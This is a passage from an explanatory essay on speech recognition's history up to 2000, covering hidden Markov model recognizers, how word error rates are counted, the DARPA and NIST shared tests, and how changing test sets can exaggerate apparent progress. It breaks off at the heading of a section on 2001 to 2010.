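# Speech recognition's error rates and what they show about the shape of AI progress

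## How speech recognition works and how its errors are counted

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts recorded speech into written words. Dictation programs, voice assistants and automatic captions depend on it. Research began around 1950 with machines that could identify a few spoken digits. Since the late 1980s, the field has kept unusually good records of its progress through a series of shared tests in which competing laboratories transcribed the same recordings. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for the tests, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them.

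Speech recognition is a useful case for anyone who forecasts AI. In a common account of its history, error rates stopped falling in the 2000s, and then, from about 2009, neural networks with many layers took over a central component and the error rate on a standard test of telephone speech fell by about two thirds in eight years. If that account is right, an AI capability can stall for years and then improve suddenly, and a forecaster who extends the flat line will miss the improvement. If progress never stopped, or the fall came in many small steps, the lesson is different. To tell which happened, we need to know what a recognizer contained, what an error rate counts, and which numbers can be fairly compared.

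### The classical recognizer

From the early 1990s until about 2010, nearly all large systems used the same basic design. In *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*, Gales and Young (2007) noted that the framework had not changed significantly in a decade or more, although the techniques within it had become very elaborate.

The design treats transcription as a problem of probability: given this sound, which sequence of words is the most probable? Bayes' rule splits the problem into two parts that engineers could estimate separately:

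P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability of a word sequence given the recording. The acoustic model supplies the first factor on the right, which is the probability that a person speaking those words would produce that sound. The second factor, from the language model, is the probability of the words without considering the recording. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The full rule also divides by the probability of the sound itself, but this is the same for every candidate transcript, so it does not affect which one is most probable.

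A speech recognizer first divides the waveform into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds, each starting 10 milliseconds after the last (Huang, Baker and Reddy, *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, 2014), so one second of speech yields 100 frames. For each frame, it measures the energy in different frequency bands, on a scale that roughly follows the resolution of the human ear, and compresses the result. It then adds figures for how fast these measurements are changing, which brings the total to about 40 numbers per frame (Young, *Statistical Modelling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)*, 2001). Engineers call these numbers features, and every later stage works from them alone.

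A pronunciation dictionary connects the features to words by spelling each word as a string of phones, the basic sounds of a language, of which English has around 45. Each phone has its own small hidden Markov model (HMM), a chain of three states that stand roughly for the beginning, middle and end of the sound. At every frame the model either stays in its current state or moves on to the next, each with some probability. Because it can stay in a state, the same chain works for speech at different speeds. A drawled vowel passes through the same states but takes up more frames. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only features, and the recognizer has to infer which state produced each frame. Joining the chains of a word's phones end to end gives a model of the word, and joining word models gives a model of a sentence.

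Each state also needs a way to score a frame, by estimating how likely the frame's 40 numbers are if the speaker is, for example, halfway through an "oo". People say "oo" differently, so a single bell curve for each number is not enough. The classical systems used a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell curves that can cover several typical ways of producing the same sound. Young gives 10 to 32 components per state as the usual range.

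The vowel in "mood" differs slightly from the vowel in "cool" because the consonants on either side affect it. Systems therefore modelled triphones, with a separate model of each phone for every possible pair of left and right neighbours. With 45 phones, there are 45³, or about 91,000, triphones and some 273,000 states, and many of those contexts rarely occur in the training recordings. Young and Woodland (1993), in *The use of state tying in continuous speech recognition*, clustered states that sound alike and let the states in each cluster share parameters, which keeps the model's size in proportion to the data. Later systems clustered states using decision trees that split them by the character of the neighbouring phones, so even a context absent from the training data had a model. Large systems ended up with 5,000 to 10,000 of these tied states. With a mean and a variance for each of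 40 features, that comes to between 4 and 26 million numbers. A training algorithm found them by repeatedly estimating which frames belong to which states and recomputing the bell curves from that estimate.

The language model was an n-gram, which estimates the probability of each word from the one, two or three words before it, using counts from large collections of text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows more than 10¹⁴ three-word sequences, most of which don't appear in any collection, so the model often has to fall back on counts of shorter ones. It also ignores earlier words, even when they are useful. In Young's example, "the warden locked the cell door", "warden" is a good clue to "locked". But if "with a limp" is added after "warden", a three-word model has to predict "locked" from "a limp" alone.

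The last step is decoding, the search for the word sequence with the highest combined score. There are too many possible sequences to score each one, so the decoder extends many partial transcripts at once and drops those that score too far below the best. Many systems made several passes over a recording, first a fast one with simple models to narrow the choice, then slower ones with better models.

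Researchers knew that parts of this were wrong. Young named three assumptions that worried the field: that each frame is independent of its neighbours once the state is fixed, that speech is a string of separate phones, and that only the last few words matter. Attempts to relax them had brought disappointing results, and Young concluded that the systems were "climbing to a local maximum" while better solutions lay elsewhere. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) described a separate weakness of the GMM in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. They compared it to describing the surface of a sphere with the usual bell curves, which takes a very large number of parameters when the right kind of formula needs only a few. Deep neural networks replaced the GMM around 2010 but at first left the HMM states, the dictionary and the search in place.

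### Counting errors

The standard measure is word error rate (WER). A scoring program compares the recognizer's output with a reference transcript that a person has made, and counts the words substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N words in the reference,

WER = 100% × (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the warden locked the cell door" and the recognizer returns "the warden looked at the cell door". The reference transcript has six words. "Looked" for "locked" is a substitution, "at" is an insertion, and there are no deletions, so the word error rate (WER) is 2/6, or 33%. The rate can be much higher in real conversation. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, score a 13-word utterance from a telephone call in which the recognizer made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a WER of 76.9%.

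WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors but do not lengthen the reference. If the speaker says "no" and the system outputs "I don't know", the output has one substitution and two insertions against a one-word reference, so the WER is 300%. Subtracting WER from 100% therefore does not give the share of words the system got right, although people often read it that way.

The error count depends on choices that the formula doesn't specify. One is the alignment, the pairing of output words with reference words. According to its manual, NIST's scoring program, sclite, looks for the pairing with the lowest total weight, where an insertion or deletion has a weight of 3 and a substitution has a weight of 4. These weights affect only the pairing, and each error then counts once. Another choice is normalization. Scorers usually treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same, unify British and American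 spelling, and remove or standardize "uh" and "um". NIST's format also lets a transcriber mark a mumbled "the" as optional, so that a system isn't penalized for leaving it out. Because two laboratories with different rules can report different error rates for identical output, comparisons within one official evaluation are more trustworthy than comparisons across papers.

The reference transcript has errors too. NIST's *ASR Metrics* puts the WER of the human closed captions in one news collection at 10.3%. Errors in the reference hardly matter when a system's own error rate is high. But as systems approach human accuracy, Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo explain in *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*, ambiguity in the reference makes up a disproportionate share of the remaining "errors". Larger test sets and more careful transcripts help, but they are very expensive.

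WER gives every word the same weight, so dropping an "of" counts as much as turning "locked" into "looked". *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) points out that current neural systems' gains often come from frequent words with little meaning, while the average hides mistakes in names and technical terms, which do more damage. Jurafsky and Martin report general agreement that a weighted measure would be better, but no agreement on which one. WER is therefore a fair measure of progress in transcription but a rougher measure of progress in usefulness.

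### Points, percentages and logarithms

The same error rates can look like steady progress or a slowdown, depending on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a share of the earlier error. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate in NIST's evaluation of broadcast news fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year. That is a fall of 2.7 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 17%. If the error kept falling by 2.7 points a year, it would reach zero in five more years, whereas with the same relative reduction each year it would then be 5.4% and still falling by about one point a year.

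Speech researchers mostly report relative reductions in error, and they draw their charts to match. The well-known chart of benchmark history that Huang and colleagues reproduce has a logarithmic axis, on which 1%, 10% and 100% are equally spaced, so a fall from 40% to 20% covers the same height as a fall from 4% to 2%. An error rate that halves every five years (40%, 20%, 10%, 5%) is a straight line on this axis. On an ordinary axis it is a curve that flattens out, and a reader could easily mistake the flatter end for a stall in progress.

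A logarithmic scale suits a quantity that cannot go below zero, but it distorts progress near the bottom. If 3 percentage points of the measured error come from mistakes in the reference transcript, no recognizer can remove them. A fall from 13% to 8% is then a 38% reduction in measured error, but a 50% reduction in the errors the system could remove. As the measured error approaches the 3% floor, the curve flattens for reasons that have little to do with the pace of research.

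### The test sets

An error rate means little without the name of the test. Jurafsky and Martin's rough figures for the best systems of 2023–24 range, in English, from 1.4% on clearly recorded audiobooks to 25.5% on dinner-party conversation recorded by distant microphones. For Swahili sentences read aloud, the figure is 51.2%. Eight test sets matter for the history.

| Test set | Type of speech | Main period of use |
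|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | Read sentences, scored mostly on phones instead of words | Early 1990s to early 2010s |
| Resource Management | Read sentences with a 1,000-word vocabulary | Late 1980s to early 1990s |
| Wall Street Journal | Sentences read from the newspaper, with vocabularies of 5,000 or 20,000 words | 1990s |
| Broadcast News | Radio and television news | 1996 to 2004 |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations between strangers | 1990s to 2020s |
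| CallHome | Telephone conversations between friends or relatives | Late 1990s to 2020s |
| RT03S | Telephone conversations, many of them on mobile phones, and broadcast news | 2003 to early 2010s |
| LibriSpeech | Volunteers reading audiobooks | 2015 to 2020s |

Most of the later argument depends on telephone speech, particularly Hub5'00, the test set from the evaluation whose results NIST (2000) released that spring. In its Switchboard part, pairs of people who have just met discuss an assigned topic (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2018, *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*). In its CallHome part, friends and family talk about whatever they like, and error rates are a good deal higher. Papers that quote "Switchboard" results usually mean the first part only, but some average the two parts, and confusing the two figures can create or erase several years of apparent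 progress. RT03S is a different test set. Its English telephone section contains five-minute excerpts from 72 conversations, half from a mobile-phone collection and half from a newer one called Fisher (Fiscus, Doddington and colleagues, 2007, *2003 NIST Rich Transcription Evaluation Data*).

The organizers of these tests also deliberately moved to a harder kind of speech whenever systems got good at the current one, and error rates started again from a high level. Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo write that the field turned to recorded meetings in 2002, when the error rate on broadcast news was approaching six times the human rate and the community wanted a more difficult problem. As a result, error rates on the hardest current task stayed high for decades, even though they fell steeply on each individual test.

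### Plateau, jump or faster progress

Error rates that seem to stall and then jump may have plateaued, meaning that the best result on a fixed test hardly improved for years although people kept testing. A gap in measurement can look the same on a chart. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists English telephone speech among its tasks from 2002 to 2004 and only English meetings from 2005 on, so a line for telephone speech that ends or goes flat after 2004 may only mean that the official tests had moved to meetings.

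A jump in level is a single large improvement after which progress returns to its old pace, while a change of rate is a lasting increase in the pace itself. Suppose the error rate on a test is 20% and has been falling by 10% a year in relative terms, and a new method then cuts it to 14% in one year. If this is a one-time jump, the error rate will be 10.2% three years later. If the field now improves by 30% every year, it will be 4.8%. The first year's result is the same in both cases, so a forecaster at that point would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the new method still gains from more data and computing power. Whether any single advance in speech recognition was large enough to count as a discontinuity depends on how many years of earlier progress it was worth, which can only be calculated from the full series of error rates.

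### Matched comparisons and records

Published gains come in two kinds, and much of the disagreement about speech recognition comes from mixing them up. A matched comparison changes one component and holds everything else fixed. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* recounts an experiment by Lee and Chen that kept the same acoustic models, training data and test set but replaced a two-word language model with a three-word one. WER fell from 7.4% to 5.1%, a relative reduction of 31%. This is clear evidence about language models, but it doesn't show that the best system improved by 31%, because the best systems already had three-word models.

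The record is the lowest error rate that anyone has reported on a test, by any method. It can be far below the baseline in a matched comparison. Young reports that the first pass of Cambridge University's HTK recognizer, with plain triphone models and a three-word language model, had a WER of 38.6% on the March 2000 telephone test. The complete system added adaptation to each speaker, wider phone contexts, better training, a four-word language model and a combination of four versions of the recognizer, and its WER was 25.4%, or 34% lower. A new method that cut the simple system's error by a quarter would be an impressive improvement, but the resulting WER of about 29% would still be worse than the complete system's.

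Adding the new method to the complete system might not close that gap either, because the refinements may already correct many of the same mistakes. The record can fall without any new idea, through more training data or a larger combination of systems. A forecaster needs the record to measure how fast the capability improved, but a matched comparison is a better guide to why it improved. Hinton and colleagues distinguished the two when they summarized the first deep-network results on five large-vocabulary tasks. They reported that the networks did well against highly tuned GMM systems on all five tasks and beat the state of the art by a large margin on some.

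## 1969 to 2000: government programs and shared tests

DARPA first paid for a speech recognition program with a single deadline and no agreed test, which ended in an argument about whether it had succeeded. It later paid for yearly shared tests. The people behind both efforts had to answer a critical letter that John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, published in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in October 1969.

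### Pierce's letter and its effect

Pierce was hard to ignore. He had supervised the team that developed the transistor and, in 1966, chaired the committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, according to Liberman's *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of a leading speech researcher at IBM. In the letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", Pierce thought the field attracted money because it was glamorous, and compared it with schemes for extracting gold from the sea.

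Pierce argued that people understand speech by knowing roughly what a conversation is about and guessing the words, rather than by identifying each sound. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese essay that borrows Pierce's title, summarizes the argument with the example of a noisy train, where a native speaker can follow talk that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever anyone said was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also complained that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment", because researchers built elaborate programs, saw them fail for obscure reasons and learned nothing that anyone else could build on.

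The SAILDART (1969) archive of Stanford computer files contains a draft reply from the directory of the computer scientist John McCarthy. The draft objected that nobody yet knew how much English a machine could transcribe from sound and grammar alone. It described the possible benefit as large, because people talk four to ten times as fast as they type. A program at the time could recognize 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy, which the draft acknowledged was not good enough. It also acknowledged that experimental results were often obscure and that computer science had no settled standard for a good experiment.

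Pierce was wrong that speech recognizers would have to understand language. Later recognizers got much of the benefit of context just by counting which words follow which. His criticism of the field's methods was much stronger, and the shared tests of the 1980s were largely a response to it.

Accounts of the letter's effect differ. Furui writes that it led Bell Laboratories to stop its speech recognition research, which resumed some years later under Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT. According to the Stanford draft, written within weeks of the letter, Pierce was already ending the Bell work. If so, the letter defended a decision he had made. Liberman credits Pierce with halting most US research on the subject. Many companies and universities did leave the field or limit their work to small vocabularies of isolated words, but government funding returned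 within two years on a larger scale.

### The Speech Understanding Research program, 1971–76

Lawrence Roberts, the director of DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research program in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, according to "Developments in Artificial Intelligence", a chapter of the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Roberts recalled that Pierce, who chaired the committee, said it would be impossible to make a computer understand human speech.

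Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. A study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) considered whether a system with that vocabulary could work over the telephone by 1973, and concluded that three years was not enough. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, the group proposed a five-year program with much easier targets, and gave that program only a "moderate" chance of success. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more. The main contractors were CMU, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the research institute SRI, and two companies, Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) and System Development Corporation (SDC).

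The most successful system was Harpy, which the CMU graduate student Bruce Lowerre built in Raj Reddy's group. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, from about 1977, Reddy traces Harpy to two earlier CMU programs. Hearsay-I (1972) had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning, which made guesses and tested them against each other. The program always followed the most promising guess. It got 45% of words wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon (1974), by the graduate student James Baker, put all this knowledge into one network of states linked by probabilities and searched every path through it. Dragon made errors in 51% of sentences, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times slower.

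Lowerre's system, Harpy, kept Dragon's single network but dropped its transition probabilities and searched only part of the network. A program compiled the grammar, the pronunciations and the ways sounds change between words into this network beforehand. Each path from start to finish was one permitted sentence in one permitted pronunciation. Harpy cut the recording into segments of about 50 milliseconds, compared each segment with 98 stored sound templates, and moved through the network from left to right. At each segment, it extended the surviving paths by one step, scored them, and kept only those scoring close to the best.

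Beam search follows several possible transcripts at once and drops those that score badly. If a user said "list the papers", the program would keep paths for both "list the papers" and "list the pages" through the shared vowel and separate them at the next consonant, but it would drop a path beginning "how many" during the first word. Because the program keeps several candidates, one badly spoken sound does not ruin the transcript. The number of candidates also stays small, and the program never has to go back and try again. However, it cannot recover a correct path that it dropped for scoring badly early on. According to Huang and colleagues, beam search remained the most widely used search method for decades.

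Harpy's results look good beside the targets that the study group had set:

| | Target (1971) | Harpy (1976) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many cooperative speakers, slight tuning for each | Three men and two women, 20 to 30 tuning sentences each |
| Conditions | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Semantic error | Under 10% | 5% |
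| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | 28 million instructions |

Harpy had a word error rate of 3%. Its sister system, Hearsay-II, had a semantic error rate of 16% with the same grammar and 26% with a more complex grammar. A semantic error is an interpretation that would make the system do the wrong thing, so a harmless mistake in a small word does not count.

### Did the program meet its targets?

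Reddy called the program a rare case in AI of a five-year prediction that came true "on time and within budget". DARPA still ended it without funding the second five years. According to the National Academies Press chapter, nobody had fully worked out at the start how to test the systems, and some researchers and DARPA managers believed the program had failed.

Whether Harpy met the speed target depends on which computer is assumed. The target was a response within "a few times real time", and Harpy missed it by a wide margin, taking 80 seconds to process one second of speech. IEEE's *Speech Recognition*, a set of lecture slides from 2021, lists this as a qualification to Harpy's success. But the study group had assumed a computer that executed 100 million instructions a second, and CMU ran Harpy on one that executed 0.35 million. In 80 seconds, that machine executed 28 million instructions,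 which the assumed computer would have completed in about 0.3 seconds, well within the target.

The difficulty of the task is a more serious problem. Harpy accepted only sentences that fitted an artificial grammar for retrieving documents, so at most points it had few possible next words to choose from. IBM's researchers measured this with perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H

H is the entropy of the language in bits per word, which measures how uncertain the next word is on average, given the words so far. A perplexity of 8 means the next word is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. A task with a 1,000-word vocabulary can therefore be easy or hard. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009), who led the IBM group, gives a perplexity of 2 for the DARPA task and 7 for IBM's own first task, and he puts "met its goals" in quotation marks. His figure may not apply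 to Harpy, because his sample sentences are about ships and come from a later DARPA task. Still, comparisons between the 3% error rate in 1976 and later rates have to allow for a grammar that excluded almost everything a person might say.

The scores of the other contractors are uncertain too. The IEEE slides give 44% accuracy for BBN's system and 24% for SDC's, but the National Academies Press chapter reports that the system SDC developed with SRI was never tested. J.C.R. Licklider, a former head of the DARPA office, believed the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device", according to the National Research Council. Others concluded that short-term milestones can kill an immature field. Harpy has a good claim to have met the written targets, but those targets did not measure what the sponsor wanted to buy, and the program had no yearly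 scores to show that the field was improving.

### Why hidden Markov models won

IBM took a different approach, without DARPA's money. Jelinek, an information theorist, recalls that the company set up a speech group in 1972 because it feared that customers would run out of uses for more computing power, and speech recognition would need a lot of it. He and his colleagues treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel, and looked for the most probable original message. The group introduced the split between an acoustic model and a language model, and coined both terms.

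From about 1978 the group worked on Tangora, a dictation system named after a champion typist. It had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, required a pause between words and needed separate training for each speaker. It met its goal of running in nearly real time by 1984. The language model could no longer be an artificial grammar, because people were reading from real office correspondence. The group's linguist offered to write "a little grammar" of English but never did, so the group based the model on counts of three-word sequences in text.

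Simple counts would give any sequence missing from the training text a probability of zero, and the recognizer could never output it. The group therefore mixed the counts for three words with the counts for two and for one:

P(c | a, b) = λ₃ f(c | a, b) + λ₂ f(c | b) + λ₁ f(c)

Here f(c | a, b) is the share of occurrences of the pair "a b" in the training text that were followed by word c. The three weights sum to 1, and the group chose them to give the best prediction. If "warden locked the" never occurs in the text, the model still gives "the" a reasonable probability after "warden locked", because "locked the" is common and "the" is very common. The IBM group also introduced Gaussian mixtures, triphones and the decision trees that cluster them, all of which became part of the classical recognizer.

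Many experts thought HMMs were too crude for language. Linguists knew that no natural language fits a model with a finite number of states, and many AI researchers expected recognition to need explicit knowledge of grammar and of the world. Baker's Dragon departed sharply from the prevailing view at CMU. Huang and colleagues answer that the model is an approximation and does not have to be a true theory of language. If something in the past affects the next word, the designer can give it its own state.

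The 1976 results did not settle whether speech recognizers should use probabilities. Jelinek calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the DARPA recognizers, but by Reddy's account the first to meet the specification was Harpy, which had dropped Dragon's probabilities. Computing time was one obstacle to the probabilistic approach. After Baker moved to IBM with his wife and collaborator, Janet Baker, they developed a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took roughly an hour to decode one sentence, according to the National Academies Press chapter.

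HMMs won in the following decade because they could use resources that were becoming cheaper. An algorithm estimates their parameters from recordings, so a laboratory with more speech can train a more detailed model without asking an expert for more rules. One search covers sounds, words and sentences together, so the recognizer does not have to decide early where one sound ends and the next begins. Reddy's own laboratory switched to HMMs for Sphinx-I in 1987, which Huang and colleagues call the first system to recognize speech without training on the individual speaker. Its successor, Sphinx-II, had the highest accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation.

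### The restart and the common tests

DARPA resumed large-scale speech research in 1984 as part of its Strategic Computing Program, a plan to spend $1 billion on AI and computer hardware over ten years. Charles Wayne began a new speech program there in 1986. CMU, BBN, SRI and MIT took part again, and this time DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

The first common task was Resource Management, in which speakers read out questions about naval ships. DARPA funded a collection of about 25,000 utterances by 160 people, and every laboratory could train on the same recordings. Six times between March 1987 and June 1990, the organizers sent out new recordings and expected the recognizers' output within a few days. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, scored all the output with the same software and published every laboratory's result. As each task became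 too easy, the tests moved from sentences read aloud with a 1,000-word vocabulary to newspaper text with vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words, spontaneous requests for flight information, news broadcasts and telephone conversations.

Jelinek helped build the supply of data. In 1987 he visited Wayne's superior at DARPA to argue for large shared collections of text. He thought IBM could not hold them because the texts' owners would charge such a rich company too much. Wayne organized what became the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania.

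NIST released the English scores from its March 2000 telephone test on April 5 and revised them several times over the next five weeks (NIST, 2000). BBN had found a bug in its system, and AT&T had adapted to one conversation incorrectly. NIST put the corrected results in the main table and kept the faulty ones on file with the suffix "bug", so anyone could see what had changed. The corrected runs were no longer strictly blind, since both laboratories had already seen a first set of scores. The table also includes poor results that a laboratory would probably not have advertised, such as Mississippi State University's WER of 49.1%, nearly twice the winner's.

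According to Liberman, DARPA at first wanted the tests mainly to convince sceptics that the new program would avoid the "glamour and deceit" that Pierce's letter had criticised. Many researchers complained that they felt sent back to kindergarten. But the tests also let newcomers enter the field without first collecting data, and the annual scores gave DARPA evidence of gradual progress to defend the budget before any product had established the field's reputation.

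Wayne's tests differed from the program of 1971–76 less in scientific ambition than in having no pass mark. Newell's group had already called for public data in 1971, but Roberts's program ended with a single pass-or-fail demonstration, and the follow-on money depended on how people read the result. Under Wayne's tests, the scores would still show an improvement over the year before even if a laboratory had a bad year or the whole field fell short of human performance.

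The shared tests may also have narrowed the range of methods, according to the National Academies Press chapter, because every laboratory quickly adopted whatever had worked best in the last test. An example comes from the 1996 summer workshop on conversational speech at Johns Hopkins University, as described by ISIP, the speech research group at Mississippi State University. One team replaced part of the usual acoustic model with a neural network and reduced WER from 64.9% to 59%. That was by far the largest gain of the four projects, but another team started from 46.4%. In a yearly competition, few laboratories would abandon a system at 46% for one at 59%, even if the new method was promising.

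### The error rates

Telephone conversation was the hardest of the tasks in the 1990s. After a trial in late 1994, the first full evaluation on Switchboard took place in April 1995, and ISIP reports that the best system had a WER of 43%. In autumn 1997, NIST tested six laboratories on conversations from Switchboard-II, a newer collection, and from CallHome:

| Laboratory, autumn 1997 | Switchboard-II | CallHome | Overall |
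|---|---|---|---|
| BBN | 35.5% | 53.7% | 44.9% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 35.1% | 54.4% | 45.1% |
| Cambridge University | 39.2% | 57.6% | 48.7% |
| Dragon Systems | 39.9% | 57.4% | 48.9% |
| Boston University | 41.5% | 58.2% | 50.1% |
| SRI | 42.5% | 57.5% | 50.2% |

By March 2000, Cambridge was ahead of the other laboratories by a statistically significant margin, though only about five points separated first from last overall. *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech*, by Hain, Woodland and colleagues, reports a WER of 25.4% on Hub5'00, with 19.3% on the Switchboard part (calls between strangers) and 31.4% on the CallHome part (calls between friends and relatives). AT&T had 29.0% overall, BBN 29.1% and SRI 30.2%. Every laboratory did far worse on CallHome than on Switchboard.

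Joined to the earlier figures and the news broadcasts, the record up to 2000 looks like this:

| Date | Test | WER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Several small tasks (Hearsay-I) | 45% | Reddy |
| 1976 | Document retrieval, 1,011 words (Harpy) | 3% | Reddy |
| April 1995 | Switchboard, best system | 43% | ISIP |
| Autumn 1997 | Switchboard-II, best system | 35.1% | ISIP |
| Autumn 1997 | CallHome, best system | 53.7% | ISIP |
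| 1997 | Broadcast News, best system | 16.2% | Pallett and colleagues |
| September 1998 | Switchboard-II and CallHome, Cambridge's system | 39.5% | Hain and colleagues |
| Late 1998 | Broadcast News, best system | 13.5% | Pallett and colleagues |
| March 2000 | Hub5'00, Switchboard part, Cambridge's system | 19.3% | Hain and colleagues |
| March 2000 | Hub5'00, CallHome part, Cambridge's system | 31.4% | Hain and colleagues |

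The table leaves out the tests on read speech between 1987 and 1995, whose results Huang and colleagues plot on their chart without printing the values.

The Broadcast News figures are the lowest error rates from systems with no limit on computing. NIST also ran a category for systems that processed a recording in less than ten times its length, and the best of those had a WER of 16.1% in 1998, almost exactly the same as the best result without a limit in 1997. The best published scores were therefore better than a customer could have got from a desktop computer, and part of each year's progress was reaching the previous year's accuracy with less computing.

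### Where the gains came from

No single invention accounts for these falls. Liberman describes the history as a very large number of small algorithmic improvements that accumulated over decades "without any major breakthroughs". Cambridge's work on telephone speech allows a closer look, because Hain and colleagues measured most of their changes separately on the 1998 test:

| Technique | Reduction in WER, in percentage points |
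|---|---|
| Adaptation to each speaker, with a smoother language model | 2.5 |
| Discriminative training | 2.4 |
| Probabilities for alternative pronunciations | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Combining four versions of the recognizer | 1.0 |
| Choosing words by their individual probabilities | About 1 |
| Two neighbouring phones on each side instead of one | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| A further adjustment to each speaker's voice | 0.5 to 0.8 |

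Speaker adaptation uses a first, rough transcript of a person's speech to shift the acoustic model's bell curves towards that person's voice, and then transcribes the recording again. It was already helping in 1995, when the best error rate on Switchboard was 43% with adaptation and 50% without. Wider context also helped, in a line of work that began with IBM's triphones, which took account of one neighbouring sound on each side. Quinphones, which took account of two, lowered the error rate further, but by less than a percentage point.

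Discriminative training was the most important novelty of 2000. Classical training adjusts an acoustic model to make each training recording as probable as possible given its correct transcript. It pays no attention to wrong transcripts, so a change that helps "locked" may help "looked" just as much. Maximum mutual information estimation adjusts the model to increase

F = Σ log [ P(sound | correct words) × P(correct words) / Σ P(sound | words) × P(words) ]

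The outer sum runs over the training recordings, and the sum in the denominator runs over every possible word sequence. To raise F, the model has to make the correct words fit the sound better than other sequences do. Nobody can list every sequence, so the Cambridge group ran a recognizer over the training data once and kept a compact graph of the plausible ones for each recording. Training this way cut the WER of a triphone system on the 1998 test from 45.1% to 42.7%. Woodland and Povey (2000) used up to 265 hours of speech and knew of no larger application of the idea, which was about a decade old.

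System combination works because different recognizers make different mistakes. Cambridge ran four versions of its recognizer, listed the competing words at each point in the sentence with their probabilities, and picked the word with the most support. NIST combined the output of several laboratories, but its error rate of 25.1% was only slightly lower than the 25.4% Cambridge reached alone, because the leading recognizers had so much in common by 2000.

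Cambridge had added five techniques to its system since 1998: discriminative training, pronunciation probabilities, the further voice adjustment, word-by-word choice, and a way of sharing bell curves between similar states, which was worth 0.3 to 0.5 points. Their separate gains sum to between 5.6 and 6.4 points. The complete system's error rate on the 1998 test fell by only 4.5 points, from 39.5% to 35.0%, even though the group had also doubled the vocabulary and added training data. Some of the techniques corrected the same errors. This is a small example, from one laboratory over 18 months, of the gap between a matched comparison and the record.

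The share that came from data is harder to isolate, because laboratories usually changed data and methods together. For the 1998 news evaluation, Woodland, Hain and colleagues doubled the recorded speech used for training, added more news text, and introduced new ways to correct for differences between voices (*The 1998 HTK Broadcast News Transcription System*, 1999). For the telephone system of 2000, the Cambridge group added the 50,000 most frequent words from a collection of broadcast news text to its word list, which cut the share of spoken words missing from the vocabulary from 0.94% to 0.38%. Even if each missing word had caused one or two errors, the larger list could have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

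### Why a chart of all the tests misleads

NIST's well-known chart plots all of these tests on one error axis, from read sentences in 1988 to telephone calls. Each harder task starts a new line much higher up, so the error rate on the newest task goes up as often as down from year to year. The table above is even more misleading as a record of progress, because WER rises from 3% in 1976 to 43% in 1995 as the task gets harder. Harpy, the 1976 system, was programmed with nearly everything its speakers were allowed to say.

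What people could do with the technology depended just as much on the task. In July 1997, Dragon Systems, which the Bakers had founded, began selling a dictation program for continuous speech with a 23,000-word vocabulary. Reviewers praised it, but a few months later the best laboratory systems got nearly half the words wrong in NIST's telephone test.

A change of recordings can distort the trend even when the task's name stays the same. Hain and colleagues ran the same system on the 1998 and 2000 telephone tests. Its WER was 32.5% on Switchboard-II and 37.4% on CallHome in the 1998 test, but 19.3% on Switchboard and 31.4% on CallHome in the 2000 test. They suggest that the speakers in the newer Switchboard part hesitated and restarted less, and that the recordings were generally less noisy. Cambridge had also trained the system mostly on calls from the original Switchboard collection, which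 the 2000 test used again.

Cambridge's official error rate fell from 39.5% in 1998 to 25.4% in 2000, a relative reduction of 36%, but on the same recordings the reduction was 11%. Roughly two thirds of the apparent improvement, 9.6 of 14.1 points, came from an easier test. The fall from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000 may also overstate the improvement. If the 1995 conversations were as hard as those of 1998, the comparable figure for 2000 is 32.5%, and the relative reduction over the five years is 24% instead of 55%.

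A more reliable method is to run an old system on the new test. Dragon Systems did this in 2000, when it submitted the recognizer it had entered in 1998. The old recognizer had a WER of 30.0%, slightly better than SRI's 2000 system and 4.6 points worse than Cambridge's, which was the best that year. Cambridge's WER was therefore about 15% lower than that of Dragon's 1998 system. That is close to the 11% improvement Cambridge measured over its own earlier work and well short of the 36% in the official scores.

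## 2001 to 2010: the years described as a plateau

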